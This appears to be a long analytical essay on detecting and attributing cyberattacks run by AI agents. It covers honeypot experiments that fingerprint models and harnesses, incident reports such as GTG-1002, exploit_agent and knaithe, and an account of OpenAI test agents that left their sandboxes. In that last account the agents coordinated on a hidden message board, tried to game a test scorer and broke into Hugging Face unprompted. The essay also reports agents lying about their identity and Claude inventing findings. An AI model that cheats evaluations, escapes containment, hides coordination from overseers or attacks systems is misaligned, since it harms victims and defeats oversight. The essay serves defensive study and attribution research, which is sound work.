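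To get the keys, the agent then had to write several short documents, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Each had to be long enough to show the model's writing habits. Another decoy imitated an office that approves changes to computer systems and also required a name and written text. A third, reached through SSH, prompted only for names.

Pasquini and colleagues define how much a request g reveals as

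δ(g) = E[TV(g(c), g(c′))]

where c and c′ are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(c) is the distribution of answers that c gives. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. E means the average over all pairs of combinations. The result is 0 if every combination answers alike and 1 if their answers never overlap.

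In the theory of hidden communication described earlier, the sender lowers the divergence by making each action look more ordinary. A honeypot lets the defender raise it by choosing what to ask. The researchers could not calculate δ directly, so they had AI agents build decoys, attack them, and revise them according to how easily another agent could tell the attackers apart. They also asked the attacking agents why they had behaved as they did.

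### From answers to a model

Agents often gave several names. In 32% of attacks, the agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. On the MCP decoy, 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be the same 2024 version of Claude, perhaps because that name is common in their training data. In one attack, an agent running on Grok 4.6 first claimed to be an OpenAI model. Over 123 requests, it gave 41 different names, some in several spellings.

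The researchers therefore listed placeholders and commonly borrowed names, and accepted the first name that was in the right format and not on the list. This identified the model correctly in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% if they had always taken the first name.

If there was no acceptable name, they compared the text with stored profiles. The method first splits each document into sequences of two to five characters and counts them, giving less weight to sequences that appear in most documents. It then averages the counts over everything the agent wrote in one attack, which gives a profile f. For each known model m, the defender already has an average profile T_m from test attacks. The method picks the model with the largest value of

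cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

where μ is the average of all the stored attacks and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Subtracting μ removes what all the models have in common. To add a new model, the defender needs only a few attacks by it.

Each model attacked through several harnesses, and the attacks covered seven kinds of task, from finding vulnerabilities to stealing data. On the two decoys that collected both names and text, the combined method identified the model in 90 to 92% of attacks, compared with about 7% for guessing.

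Most of this accuracy came from the names, so the headline figure depends more on how readily agents answer a question than on how distinctively they write. Using names alone identified the agent correctly in 84 to 90% of attacks, depending on the decoy. Using text alone did so in 45% of attacks on one decoy and 54% on the other. The 45% fell to 36% when the stored profiles included no attacks with the same kind of task.

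### From delays and hidden passwords to a harness

Pasquini and colleagues found that the harness influenced what an agent wrote or decided much less than the model did. They built a separate decoy to identify the harness from how it handled a few ordinary situations.

Some harnesses hide passwords and keys before the model can read them. The decoy's log contained three fake credentials, each in a different format that some harnesses hide and others leave alone. When the agent tried to log in, the credential it used, and whether part of it was missing, showed what the harness had let through.

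Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a response. The decoy left one request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded what happened. One harness might cancel the request after a certain time, while another might leave it running while the model does something else. Another test recorded whether the harness sent several requests at once or one after another.

Each observation rules out some harnesses, and the one that remains is the answer. The researchers wrote the rules for this elimination before the attacks, using the default settings of about twenty harnesses. They then tested four, and the rules identified the right one in 92% of attacks, compared with 25% for guessing.

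Firm evidence was enough to classify 44% of the attacks, and all of those classifications were correct. Another 47% depended on weaker signs, which can also result from a model's own choices, and three of those classifications were wrong. Claude Code, one of the four harnesses, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its results can't fully separate the effects of the harness from those of the model.

### When the agent is told to lie

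In another test, the researchers told six models to hide their identity and give a false name. The agents gave the false name in 92% of attacks, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepted any name that looked valid.

The text was still enough to identify the right model in 77% of the attacks in which the agent lied, compared with 81% when it had no instruction to lie. The CIA's websites had a similar weakness because their designers had changed what a visitor would notice but not the underlying code.

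The 77% is not comparable with the 54% for text alone in the main experiment, because this test used only six of the 15 models and one task, and the stored profiles covered every model, harness and task involved. The result is evidence that telling an agent to lie about a name changes its writing very little, but it doesn't show that text will usually identify three models in four.

Accuracy rose to 79% when the researchers accepted a declared name only if they had a stored profile for that model, and otherwise relied on the text. This check rejected all three false names because they belonged to real models without profiles. A defender would be safer comparing every declared name with the text.

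### Commands and clicks

Two other approaches identify a model from what it does, without asking it questions. Trace, which Ediga and Chattopadhyay described in 2026, uses the commands an agent types on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it named the right model family in 98% of sessions in a test with seven models.

That is much higher than Shibboleth's 45 to 54% for text, but Trace had an easier test. It had seven candidates instead of 15, with only one model from each family, and every agent attacked the same target in the same scenario. Shibboleth had to distinguish close relatives, such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on seven kinds of task. Using text alone, it identified the six models with a close relative on the list 44% of the time on average, compared with 53% for the other nine. The difference is small and varies a lot between models, but it is in the expected direction.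 Commands may also be more distinctive than prose, and only testing both methods on the same attacks could separate these explanations.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse the web for ordinary users. They asked 14 models to look up facts on Wikipedia and find products on Amazon, and recorded every click, scroll and key press and its timing. They were concerned that, in the reverse of a honeypot, a malicious website could work out which model was visiting and choose an attack known to work on it.

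The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of sessions labelled as a given model that really came from it with the share of that model's sessions that were labelled correctly. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, and the average over all models and tasks was about 75%. Timing was the most useful evidence. Adding random delays sharply reduced accuracy, but retraining the classifier on delayed sessions largely restored it.

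Changing the harness weakened detection more. A classifier trained on sessions from one harness did little better than guessing on sessions from another, though training on both brought the F1 score back to 74–81%. By contrast, Shibboleth's text comparison lost no more than four percentage points on a previously unseen harness. One plausible reason is that a harness affects how quickly an agent clicks but passes on the model's text almost unchanged.

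*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reverses the design by running three open-source web agents on the same model, so the differences between them come from the software around it. Together with the results on changing harnesses, this suggests that a defender who sees only an agent's behavior is often recognizing a combination of model and harness, and may have to learn each new combination separately.

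| Experiment | Evidence | Candidates | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, model | Declared names and text | 15 models | 90–92% | 7% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, model | Text alone | 15 models | 45–54% | 7% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, harness | Time limits, hidden passwords, parallel requests | 4 harnesses | 92% | 25% |
| Trace | Commands | 7 models, one per family | 98% | 14% |
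| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Clicks and timing | 14 models | 75% (average F1) | 7% |

### Attackers who are not on the list

In all these tests, the right answer was on a list of candidates. A real attacker may use a model that nobody has profiled, and a method that always picks the closest match will then give a wrong answer. For example, if such a method is right 92% of the time for models on its list, but 30% of attacks use other models, it will be right in only about 64% of attacks.

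Declared names avoid this problem, because an agent can name a model the defender has never heard of. In a small trial on the open internet, Shibboleth identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in a harness that DeepSeek had released, although neither the model nor the harness had been part of the experiments. But as with the 2024 honeypot, nobody could check whether the answer was true.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognize that a model was new. They left each model out of the training data in turn, then measured how well the classifier could separate that model's sessions from those of the other 13. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models and 0.84 at best. For Seed-2.0-Lite, which had been the easiest model to identify when the classifier was trained on it, the score was below 0.5 in three of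 the four sets of tasks. A classifier can thus mistake a model it has never seen for another one, even if the new model's behavior is very consistent.

Related models make identification harder. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that ten agents had recognisable habits, but that similar models behaved more alike, as did models trained on another model's output. A defender might therefore mistake an attacker's model for a related one. The defender could still recognise the general type of attacker, but might link two unrelated operations.

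### The agent has to touch the decoy

Pasquini and colleagues sent every agent straight to the decoy, but in a company's network an agent has to come across it. If five of 500 machines are decoys and an agent contacts machines at random, it has about a 19% chance of touching at least one decoy after contacting 20 machines, and about a 67% chance after contacting 100. An operator who uses automation to search more of the network is therefore more likely to reach a decoy, as the exposure argument predicts. An intruder who already knows which machine to attack may never touch one.

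In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) put decoys where an attacker would probably look. An AI agent read a web application's code, worked out which parts were most likely to be attacked, and planted fake pages and passwords there. Once a visitor used a decoy, the system sent all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without decoys and five with them. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had also used, broke into 20 without decoys and none with them, although only 31 of its 40 attacks on the protected applications produced valid results. In many cases its attack still worked, but against a decoy copy of the application.

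An attack can still succeed before the agent touches a decoy, because earlier requests go to the real application. The experiment also made it easy to tell which requests came from the same visitor, but Roh and colleagues note that on a real network an attacker who changed identity would look like a new visitor.

Some agents can recognise honeypots. Recognition rates were well below 40% in most of the tests in *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), but a specially prepared agent in *Rouxii* (2026) reached 97%. Agents can also mistake false evidence for real. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys.

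The longer an agent stays, the easier it is to identify. In the browsing experiment, the average F1 score rose from 27% after ten recorded events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. Vero and colleagues found that honeypots run by a language model received an average of 78.5 requests per visit, compared with 30.7 for honeypots that followed fixed rules. The figures can't be combined because they measure different things, but a convincing decoy probably gives the defender a better chance of identifying the model by drawing more requests from it.

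### Software shared by many operators

Correctly identifying the model and harness does not reveal who is operating the agent, because anyone can download a popular open model and millions of people may use the same commercial one.

In *Stinging the Swarm* (2026), 2,400 agents running on the same model attacked a decoy industrial controller. Every agent read data before changing anything, and 19,330 of the 21,098 commands that changed a setting used the same value. Agents can thus behave almost as consistently as a script, at least when they have the same model and similar instructions. This supports Ngo's expectation that catching one AI agent would help defenders catch others. But the same pattern might also come from a different operator who gave the same model the same job, or from a human attacker if the value was the obvious one to try.

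A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence suggests that two attacks share an operator. Suppose that a fifth of all AI-run attacks use the same model, and that each operator always uses one model. If one attack used this model, another attack by the same operator will always match it, while an unrelated attack will match it a fifth of the time, so the ratio is 5. If the attacks also share a harness that a tenth of attackers use, and the choice of harness is independent of the choice of model, the ratio rises to 50. If the initial odds were 1,000 to 1 against a common operator, they would still be 20 to 1 against. The ratio would be much larger for a harness that only one group had built, as long as the group had not shared it.

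An operator can also make an agent imitate somebody else. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the documented methods of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. The agents attacked two simulated networks, one business and one military, each guarded by another AI agent. They broke into the business network in all ten attempts and the military network in none of ten.

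In the successful attacks, 55 to 80% of the observed techniques were ones the imitated group is known to use. Real groups share many techniques, so a match of that size would not rule out other groups. It might still mislead an analyst who expected a particular group. The researchers conclude that techniques are no longer a reliable basis for attribution.

In eight of the ten attacks on the business network, the agents also took over the defender's own management software and used it to control the machines they had broken into, a habit that did not come from any of the five profiles. An analyst who noticed this might correctly suspect that the same kind of AI agent was behind all eight attacks, but still be wrong about who was responsible. The network's layout may have encouraged the habit, since the agents did not do this in every attack and the researchers tested only one attacking model.

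Knowing which model an agent uses can still help investigators find the operator. If only one company runs the model, investigators know whose records to ask for, and the time of the attack and the text of the agent's requests could help the company find the right account. If the operator runs an open model on private hardware, no model provider has records of the agent's requests, and anyone could have downloaded the model.

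## How attacks run by AI agents were discovered in 2025 and 2026

Defenders of real networks, unlike the researchers in the experiments, do not know which software is attacking. Most of the AI-run operations they have described were discovered in the records of the company that ran the model, on an attacker's server, or in a victim's systems. These operations are a small part of the nearly 300 incidents on Miessler's list.

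### GTG-1002 in a provider's records

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

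Human operators picked the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. The operators mainly approved the important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes, and another in which Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

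The group persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. The group's software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because the activity was sustained. This fits the earlier point that weak evidence adds up, since a provider can assess thousands of requests from the same accounts together, while each target sees only its own traffic.

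Anthropic does not say when the attacks began, so the delay before detection is unknown, but the group had already entered some organisations by then. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign and closed accounts as it found them. The group also seems to have handed some of its access to other teams, which closing the accounts would not have removed. Anthropic notified affected organisations, but its report mentions none that had noticed the intrusion on its own.

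Outsiders can check very little of this. The report contains no internet addresses, file fingerprints or other details that companies could look for in their own logs, and Anthropic does not explain why it holds the Chinese state responsible. The figure of 80 to 90% comes from Anthropic's own analysis of the speed, volume and pattern of requests. The corrected version of the report describes thousands of requests at peak activity, at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic treats this pace as proof that the model worked autonomously. The pace does rule out a person typing every command, but an ordinary scanning script can match it. Claude's recorded commands and reasoning would be better evidence that the model was making the decisions, but Anthropic has published only summaries of them.

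Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends AI to defenders and Anthropic sells it. But parts of the account embarrass the company, which makes them easier to believe. The attackers needed only a simple cover story to enlist Claude, which then exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Trying such details on a real system produces failed logins, which could have helped the targets notice the attack, although Anthropic gives no example of this.

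A provider can also detect an operation before it reaches any target. By September 2026, Google had disabled accounts and other resources of an alleged China-linked espionage group that was using Google's Gemini model to design an automated attack system. The group had only tried to build the system, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

### exploit_agent on an open server

That September, Google's analysts said they had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one under the name exploit_agent. The system watches for patches, which developers publish to fix security flaws in their software. When one appears for a popular web application, language models compare the code before and after, work out what the flaw was and write an exploit, a program that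 uses the flaw to break in. The system then runs the exploit without human approval. The method can work because a patch protects only the websites that have installed it.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the hackers' attack was the first that AI ran from end to end. Whether it was first depends on which attacks count as fully automated. Anthropic had made a similar but narrower claim about GTG-1002, in which people still approved the main steps, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without any criminal operator.

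Google found exploit_agent on a staging server, where attackers keep their tools and collect results. The server was open to the internet. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that it also held data taken from victims. Other scripts on the server guessed passwords and installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted web shells that rival attackers had left. Based on the victims' data, the operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

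There is little evidence about who operated the system. Some comments in the code were in Russian, and one was an instruction to whoever set up the system to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both. The instruction about the keys seems to be written for somebody else, so the developer and the attacker may well be different people. Google did not name a group or state.

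The same Google report supports the exposure argument more directly than most sources. In Otto's summary, tools like exploit_agent trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. Riley adds that, for now, this noise makes unrestricted agents easier to detect. But exploit_agent was found on an open server, which is a different failing from making noise on a victim's network. Hansa's developers had left a test server open a decade earlier, without any AI agent involved.

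### An agent that published its operator's files

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another case, in which the agent itself opened the server. A Chinese-speaking operator who used the names knaithe and KnYuan sent orders over Telegram, a messaging service, to an agent that ran on a DeepSeek model with an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. In response to one order, the agent started a file server, which makes a folder's contents available over the internet. It shared the operator's home folder instead of a separate one, which published the operator's target lists, attack programs, access keys and command history, along with logs of the agent's own sessions.

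Unit 42 could therefore read the agent's reasoning as well as its commands. Andy Piazza, who directs the team's threat research, told the news outlet IT Brew that its researchers also read the operator's instructions to the models and watched the operator try out attacks.

In a session from May 7, 2026, the agent received one task, and the recovered log contains no further orders. It began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and listed 84 servers running it. One had a vulnerable version but lacked the settings the attack needed. The agent then compared ten kinds of software and chose n8n, which automates office tasks and had a serious recent flaw. A search engine for internet-connected machines listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100 of these, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found three vulnerable ones. None of its attacks succeeded.

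Automation can expose an operation by increasing its volume, but an agent that selects its targets can be quieter than older kinds of automation, even if it does more than a person could in the same time. A simple script might have tried all 25,209 servers. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowed its search to save computing power. As a result, it also left traces in far fewer places.

The operator had more success with manual attacks. These accounted for every compromise that Unit 42 confirmed across more than 460 attempted targets, namely data theft from three organisations and control of 11 other systems. The operator was fairly careful, emptying folders of attack programs after use and routing requests to Western models through an intermediary. OpenAI's systems still refused some requests, and they eventually flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes was connected with the campaign.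 This happened before Unit 42 had shared its findings, so the two companies probably found the same operator independently.

Unit 42 concludes that the agent's autonomy produced evidence that "would not have existed under manual execution". That conclusion is right about the session logs, because a person who attacks by hand rarely writes down the reasons for each step. It is less certain about the open server, since people share the wrong folder too. The operator was careful elsewhere, so they would plausibly have chosen a safer folder if they had typed the command by hand. But they had also set up the AI tools to run commands without asking permission, so they lost a chance at which a person might have caught the mistake.

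As in earlier cases, software exposed the operation, and the operator's public activity helped describe who ran it. Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, China, and bases its profile on a GitHub account where the operator maintained a tool that collects news of security flaws. The profile gives aliases but no real name.

*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, from the security company Hunt.io, describes another server with open folders. Hunt.io archived them on July 9, 10 and 13. The first archive held 145 files, including attack code, material from the Thai finance ministry and logs from Hermes Agent. The server also held a remote-control program called VShell, but Hunt.io could not confirm or rule out that it was used against the ministry. If an agent opened these folders as well, the harness or its usual settings may make this mistake likely,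 and other operators who use Hermes Agent would be at risk of the same exposure. If a person opened them, the two cases are less alike than they seem.

### Notes left on victims' systems

Victims cannot usually read an attacker's session logs, but they may find the scripts that an agent wrote inside their network. Between July and September 2026, Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns against targets such as governments, manufacturers, hotels and schools (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*; summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*). In every one, the attackers broke into a web application by conventional means, installed a web shell and then handed the work to an agent. The agents used standard tools but left distinct traces, including scripts that contained section headings and notes about their reasoning.

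The agents were faster than people, but by less than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. In one attack, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands when a person was in control. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but a difference of this size would be hard to recognise from a few commands. A defender would need a longer record of commands known to come from the same intruder.

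Another campaign lasted 12 days and included more than 8,000 commands. Its traces evidently did not lead anyone to shut the intruder out during that time, so defenders can miss evidence during an attack even if it looks obvious to an investigator afterward.

*Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes similar notes in JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented in mid-2026. The agent's code included comments explaining why it prioritized certain databases. Sysdig's researchers thought that people who write malware almost never comment so heavily. Trent considers such comments an increasingly reliable sign that an agent ran the attack.

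The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they do not establish that a model ran the attack, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the script and started it by hand. Investigators also tend to find such scripts after something else has alerted them to the intrusion, so the comments usually help them understand the attacker rather than detect the attack. The comments may also become rarer as attackers read Sysdig's findings and remove them, just as Yang and Menczer expected later botnets to stop publishing refusals.

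### Cairn, ARTEX and other shared tools

Many of these attackers used systems that others had built. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers using Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents, to carry out breaches autonomously. Riley reports that Google saw Cairn in an intrusion against the American aerospace sector. Google also saw another attacker use a modified version of PentAGI, a similar program, to search for weaknesses at organisations across Asia between late August and early October 2026.

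Two security companies recognised the same program, Cairn, in attacks, which modestly supports the exposure argument. It is not evidence that one group was behind both sets of attacks, because anyone can download Cairn. The same is true of Hermes Agent, which appeared in the knaithe and Thai cases. Unit 42 also lists Hermes Agent and DeepSeek among the topics of its *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), which concerns an attacker who stole login details and databases and also planned telephone fraud.

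ARTEX, the attack program deceived by planted secrets in the decoy experiment, is another of these shared tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published at the end of October, describes it as one of several agent-based programs for testing network security that attackers had repurposed for highly automated intrusions. The report includes guidance for organisations on defending against attacks at this speed.

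ARTEX also has a weakness that its targets could exploit. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), two security teams showed that a system under attack by ARTEX can run its own code inside the container, an isolated part of the attacker's computer, that holds the program's credentials. If one of those credentials is the key to an account with a model provider, the victim could use it to trace the attack to the operator's account, which would be possible only because the attack was automated.

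A shared flaw like this could expose many operations at once, because anyone running the affected version is presumably vulnerable, however careful they are. But ARTEX's users can also learn about the flaw from the demonstration, and one fix to the program could protect them all. A victim who wanted to use the flaw would also have to consider the law, since breaking into an attacker's computer is a crime in many countries.

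### Attacks that were faster than the response

The evidence against the exposure argument comes mainly from attacks that succeeded within hours. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a large theft of login credentials that a financially motivated attacker prepared and launched in less than six hours. CyberInsider reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026, then combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and written instructions. AI agents followed the instructions to scan for vulnerable systems and collect credentials, correcting errors as they went.

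The attacker ran the agents on the cloud systems of the organisation it had broken into, according to the news site ITPro. Their traffic would therefore have reached other companies from a legitimate business's address, which would have looked less suspicious than an unfamiliar rented server. As with Kimwolf's rented home connections, blocking the address may also block its real owner. Blocking is even less useful if agents can switch addresses without waiting for an operator.

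The attack took six hours, while Mandiant measured a median of 14 days for the discovery of intrusions in 2025. If an attack this short took that long to discover, its traces might still help investigators link it to other attacks or find the operator, but the attacker would already have had the stolen credentials for about two weeks. One of Google's analysts told ITPro that criminals will prefer attacks "faster than we can respond to".

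CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was investigating an intrusion in which an attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than ten hours. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 said that organisations were "ill-equipped to detect and to respond quickly" to such attacks. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a company network that an attacker's agents breached within hours. After two flaws were disclosed in PaperCut, a print-management program, a campaign that probably relied on language models struck hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that at one of them the attacker gained control of every user account on the network within minutes.

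The agents in these cases may have been easy to detect. A detector can flag an intrusion in its first minute and still not prevent anything if an analyst reads the alert the next morning. These cases therefore weaken the exposure argument's practical conclusion more than they weaken its premise that automation leaves many traces. The attackers' advantage came from speed, so the cases also don't support the claim that software protects an operator by making fewer mistakes.

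Automation can also hide real attacks among false ones. On October 21, 2026, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. Defenders had to sort the working exploits from the rest, much as Axelsson's analysts had to find a few intrusions among a million log records.

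### Comparing the discoveries

The table compares six of these operations by what the AI did and what led defenders to it.

| Operation | Work done by AI | Who found it, and where | Trace | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of tactical work, with people approving key steps | Anthropic, in its own records | Sustained misuse of Claude accounts | A handful of successful break-ins |
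| exploit_agent | Finding flaws, writing exploits and running them | Google, on an open staging server | The attacker's own files | Data taken from victims |
| knaithe | Choosing targets and attempting attacks, all of which failed | Unit 42, on the operator's server; OpenAI, in its own records | Files that the agent published; requests that broke OpenAI's rules | Data taken from three organisations, by hand |
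| Thai finance ministry | An agent ran unattended | Hunt.io, on an open server | Agent logs and attack code | Attacker held material from the ministry |
| Web-shell campaigns | Most work after the first break-in | Unit 42, in its investigations | Notes in scripts and fast commands | Up to 12 days of activity |
| Six-hour credential theft | Scanning, theft and error correction | Google, through investigations or its own monitoring | Unknown | Large-scale theft under way within six hours |

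In three of the six attacks, defenders learned most from the attacker's own open server. This share may be high because open servers are easier for researchers to find and study. Security companies routinely search the internet for them, and a server full of logs allows a much more detailed report than an intrusion that left few traces. Attackers who kept their servers closed are therefore underrepresented, just as careful operators are missing from court records.

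Almost all of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against attacks and could benefit from either answer. Rubin's warning that organisations can't detect fast attacks gives customers a reason to buy help. So does Unit 42's later finding that agents leave distinct traces, if its products look for those traces. The published evidence is a better guide than the companies' conclusions. Unit 42's report on knaithe provides the most convincing evidence, because it quotes the agent's logs, lists the flaws the agent tried to exploit and includes confirmation from OpenAI. Hunt.io published file fingerprints that others can check. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 describes a more important campaign but gives outsiders much less to test.

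### Where the noise came from

Some of the evidence came from automation itself, because the text that the models produced remained in session logs, scripts or a provider's records. GTG-1002 could not have kept its requests out of Anthropic's records by being more careful, because it had to send them to Anthropic to use Claude. Running a model privately keeps requests from reaching a provider, but the harness may still keep logs on the operator's own machine, as Hermes Agent did.

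Carelessness is also part of the explanation, particularly for the open servers. In the knaithe case, it is hard to separate from automation, because the operator's mistake of letting an agent run commands without review also made the operation autonomous. Reviewing every command might have prevented the exposure, but it would have required the labour that the agent was supposed to save. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps of each attack, but this supervision did not reduce what Anthropic could see.

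The remaining explanation is that attackers accept noise in return for speed. Google attributes the noise to "unrestricted" execution, which suggests that an agent with limits on its pace and behavior would be quieter. The cases cannot confirm this, because no agent in the table clearly worked under such limits. A slow agent that passed for a human intruder would also be missing from the table.

The knaithe case allows an indirect comparison because the same operator both used an agent and worked by hand. The agent attacked Chinese servers with little apparent regard for who owned them. Against a government body in Malaysia, the operator worked by hand over several days, adjusted the attack and hid its origin on later visits. This resembles the CIA's decision to build tools individually for its best sources and mass-produce them for the rest. The case suggests that attackers currently use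 agents where being noticed matters less to them, which would make agents seem easier to detect than they have to be. If operators come to trust agents with their most valuable targets, they will have a reason to slow the agents down, and the advantage that Google says defenders have "for now" could shrink.

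## What this means for monitoring AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI ran the models, controlled their environment and stored their reasoning and commands. Few organisations will ever have a better view of a malicious operation, so the case is a good test of how much such records help with monitoring AI agents.

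Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, had taken part in the 2024 exchange with Ngo. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope left out how well the company had responded, so OpenAI's account is the main source on that point.

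### How isolated agents came to work together

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since there were 198 that no model in OpenAI's tests had solved. Agents that got stuck on one of these tasks often looked for a way to cheat.

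All the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal store from which agents downloaded software packages. The store did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of one another and leave messages. In May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July after agents had taken control of it, but on July 8 agents began exchanging messages there again by a different method.

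About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched had used the new message board by July 13. According to METR, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of the discussion was about the test's automatic scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would check their records for cheating. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, and one agent posted login credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. On July 11 the same agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 agents eventually took part in an attack on them. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

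### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools picked up signs of trouble several times before the break-in.

| Date | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | No recorded intervention |
| June 27 | A security tool reported agents probing the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
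| July 5 | The package store had failed under the agents' heavy use | OpenAI found that agents had administrator control, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security tool reported unusual requests connected with the package store | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |
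| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies established the connection |

The agents exposed themselves through volume and clumsy probing, which is consistent with the exposure argument. The failure of the package store fits Ngo's remark that agents with more labour are more detectable especially well, because a small group of agents would not have overloaded it. Yet detecting this activity did not stop the operation. By June 27 the responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the store to communicate. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders handling incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board.

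Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Almost eight days passed between the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server and the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. That alert was about a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

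Hugging Face noticed sooner, although it knew much less about the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sort its security logs and that a correlation between several signals revealed the break-in. According to the company's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had by then spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible and could reconstruct thousands of their actions as parts of one operation, but when it announced the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model they used and could not attribute the operation.

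### What the stored records were worth

Once METR's investigators knew about the message board, they could easily find its users. The agents began their messages with the same two letters so they would sort ahead of other entries in a list. One search for the board's location followed by those letters returned 1,196 transcripts. To check how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

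This is the strongest case for the exposure argument, because a habit that helped the agents cooperate also linked them to one another. The transcripts also contained their reasoning. When one agent found the others, its reasoning began "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Human conspirators would rarely leave investigators such a clear record of when and why they joined.

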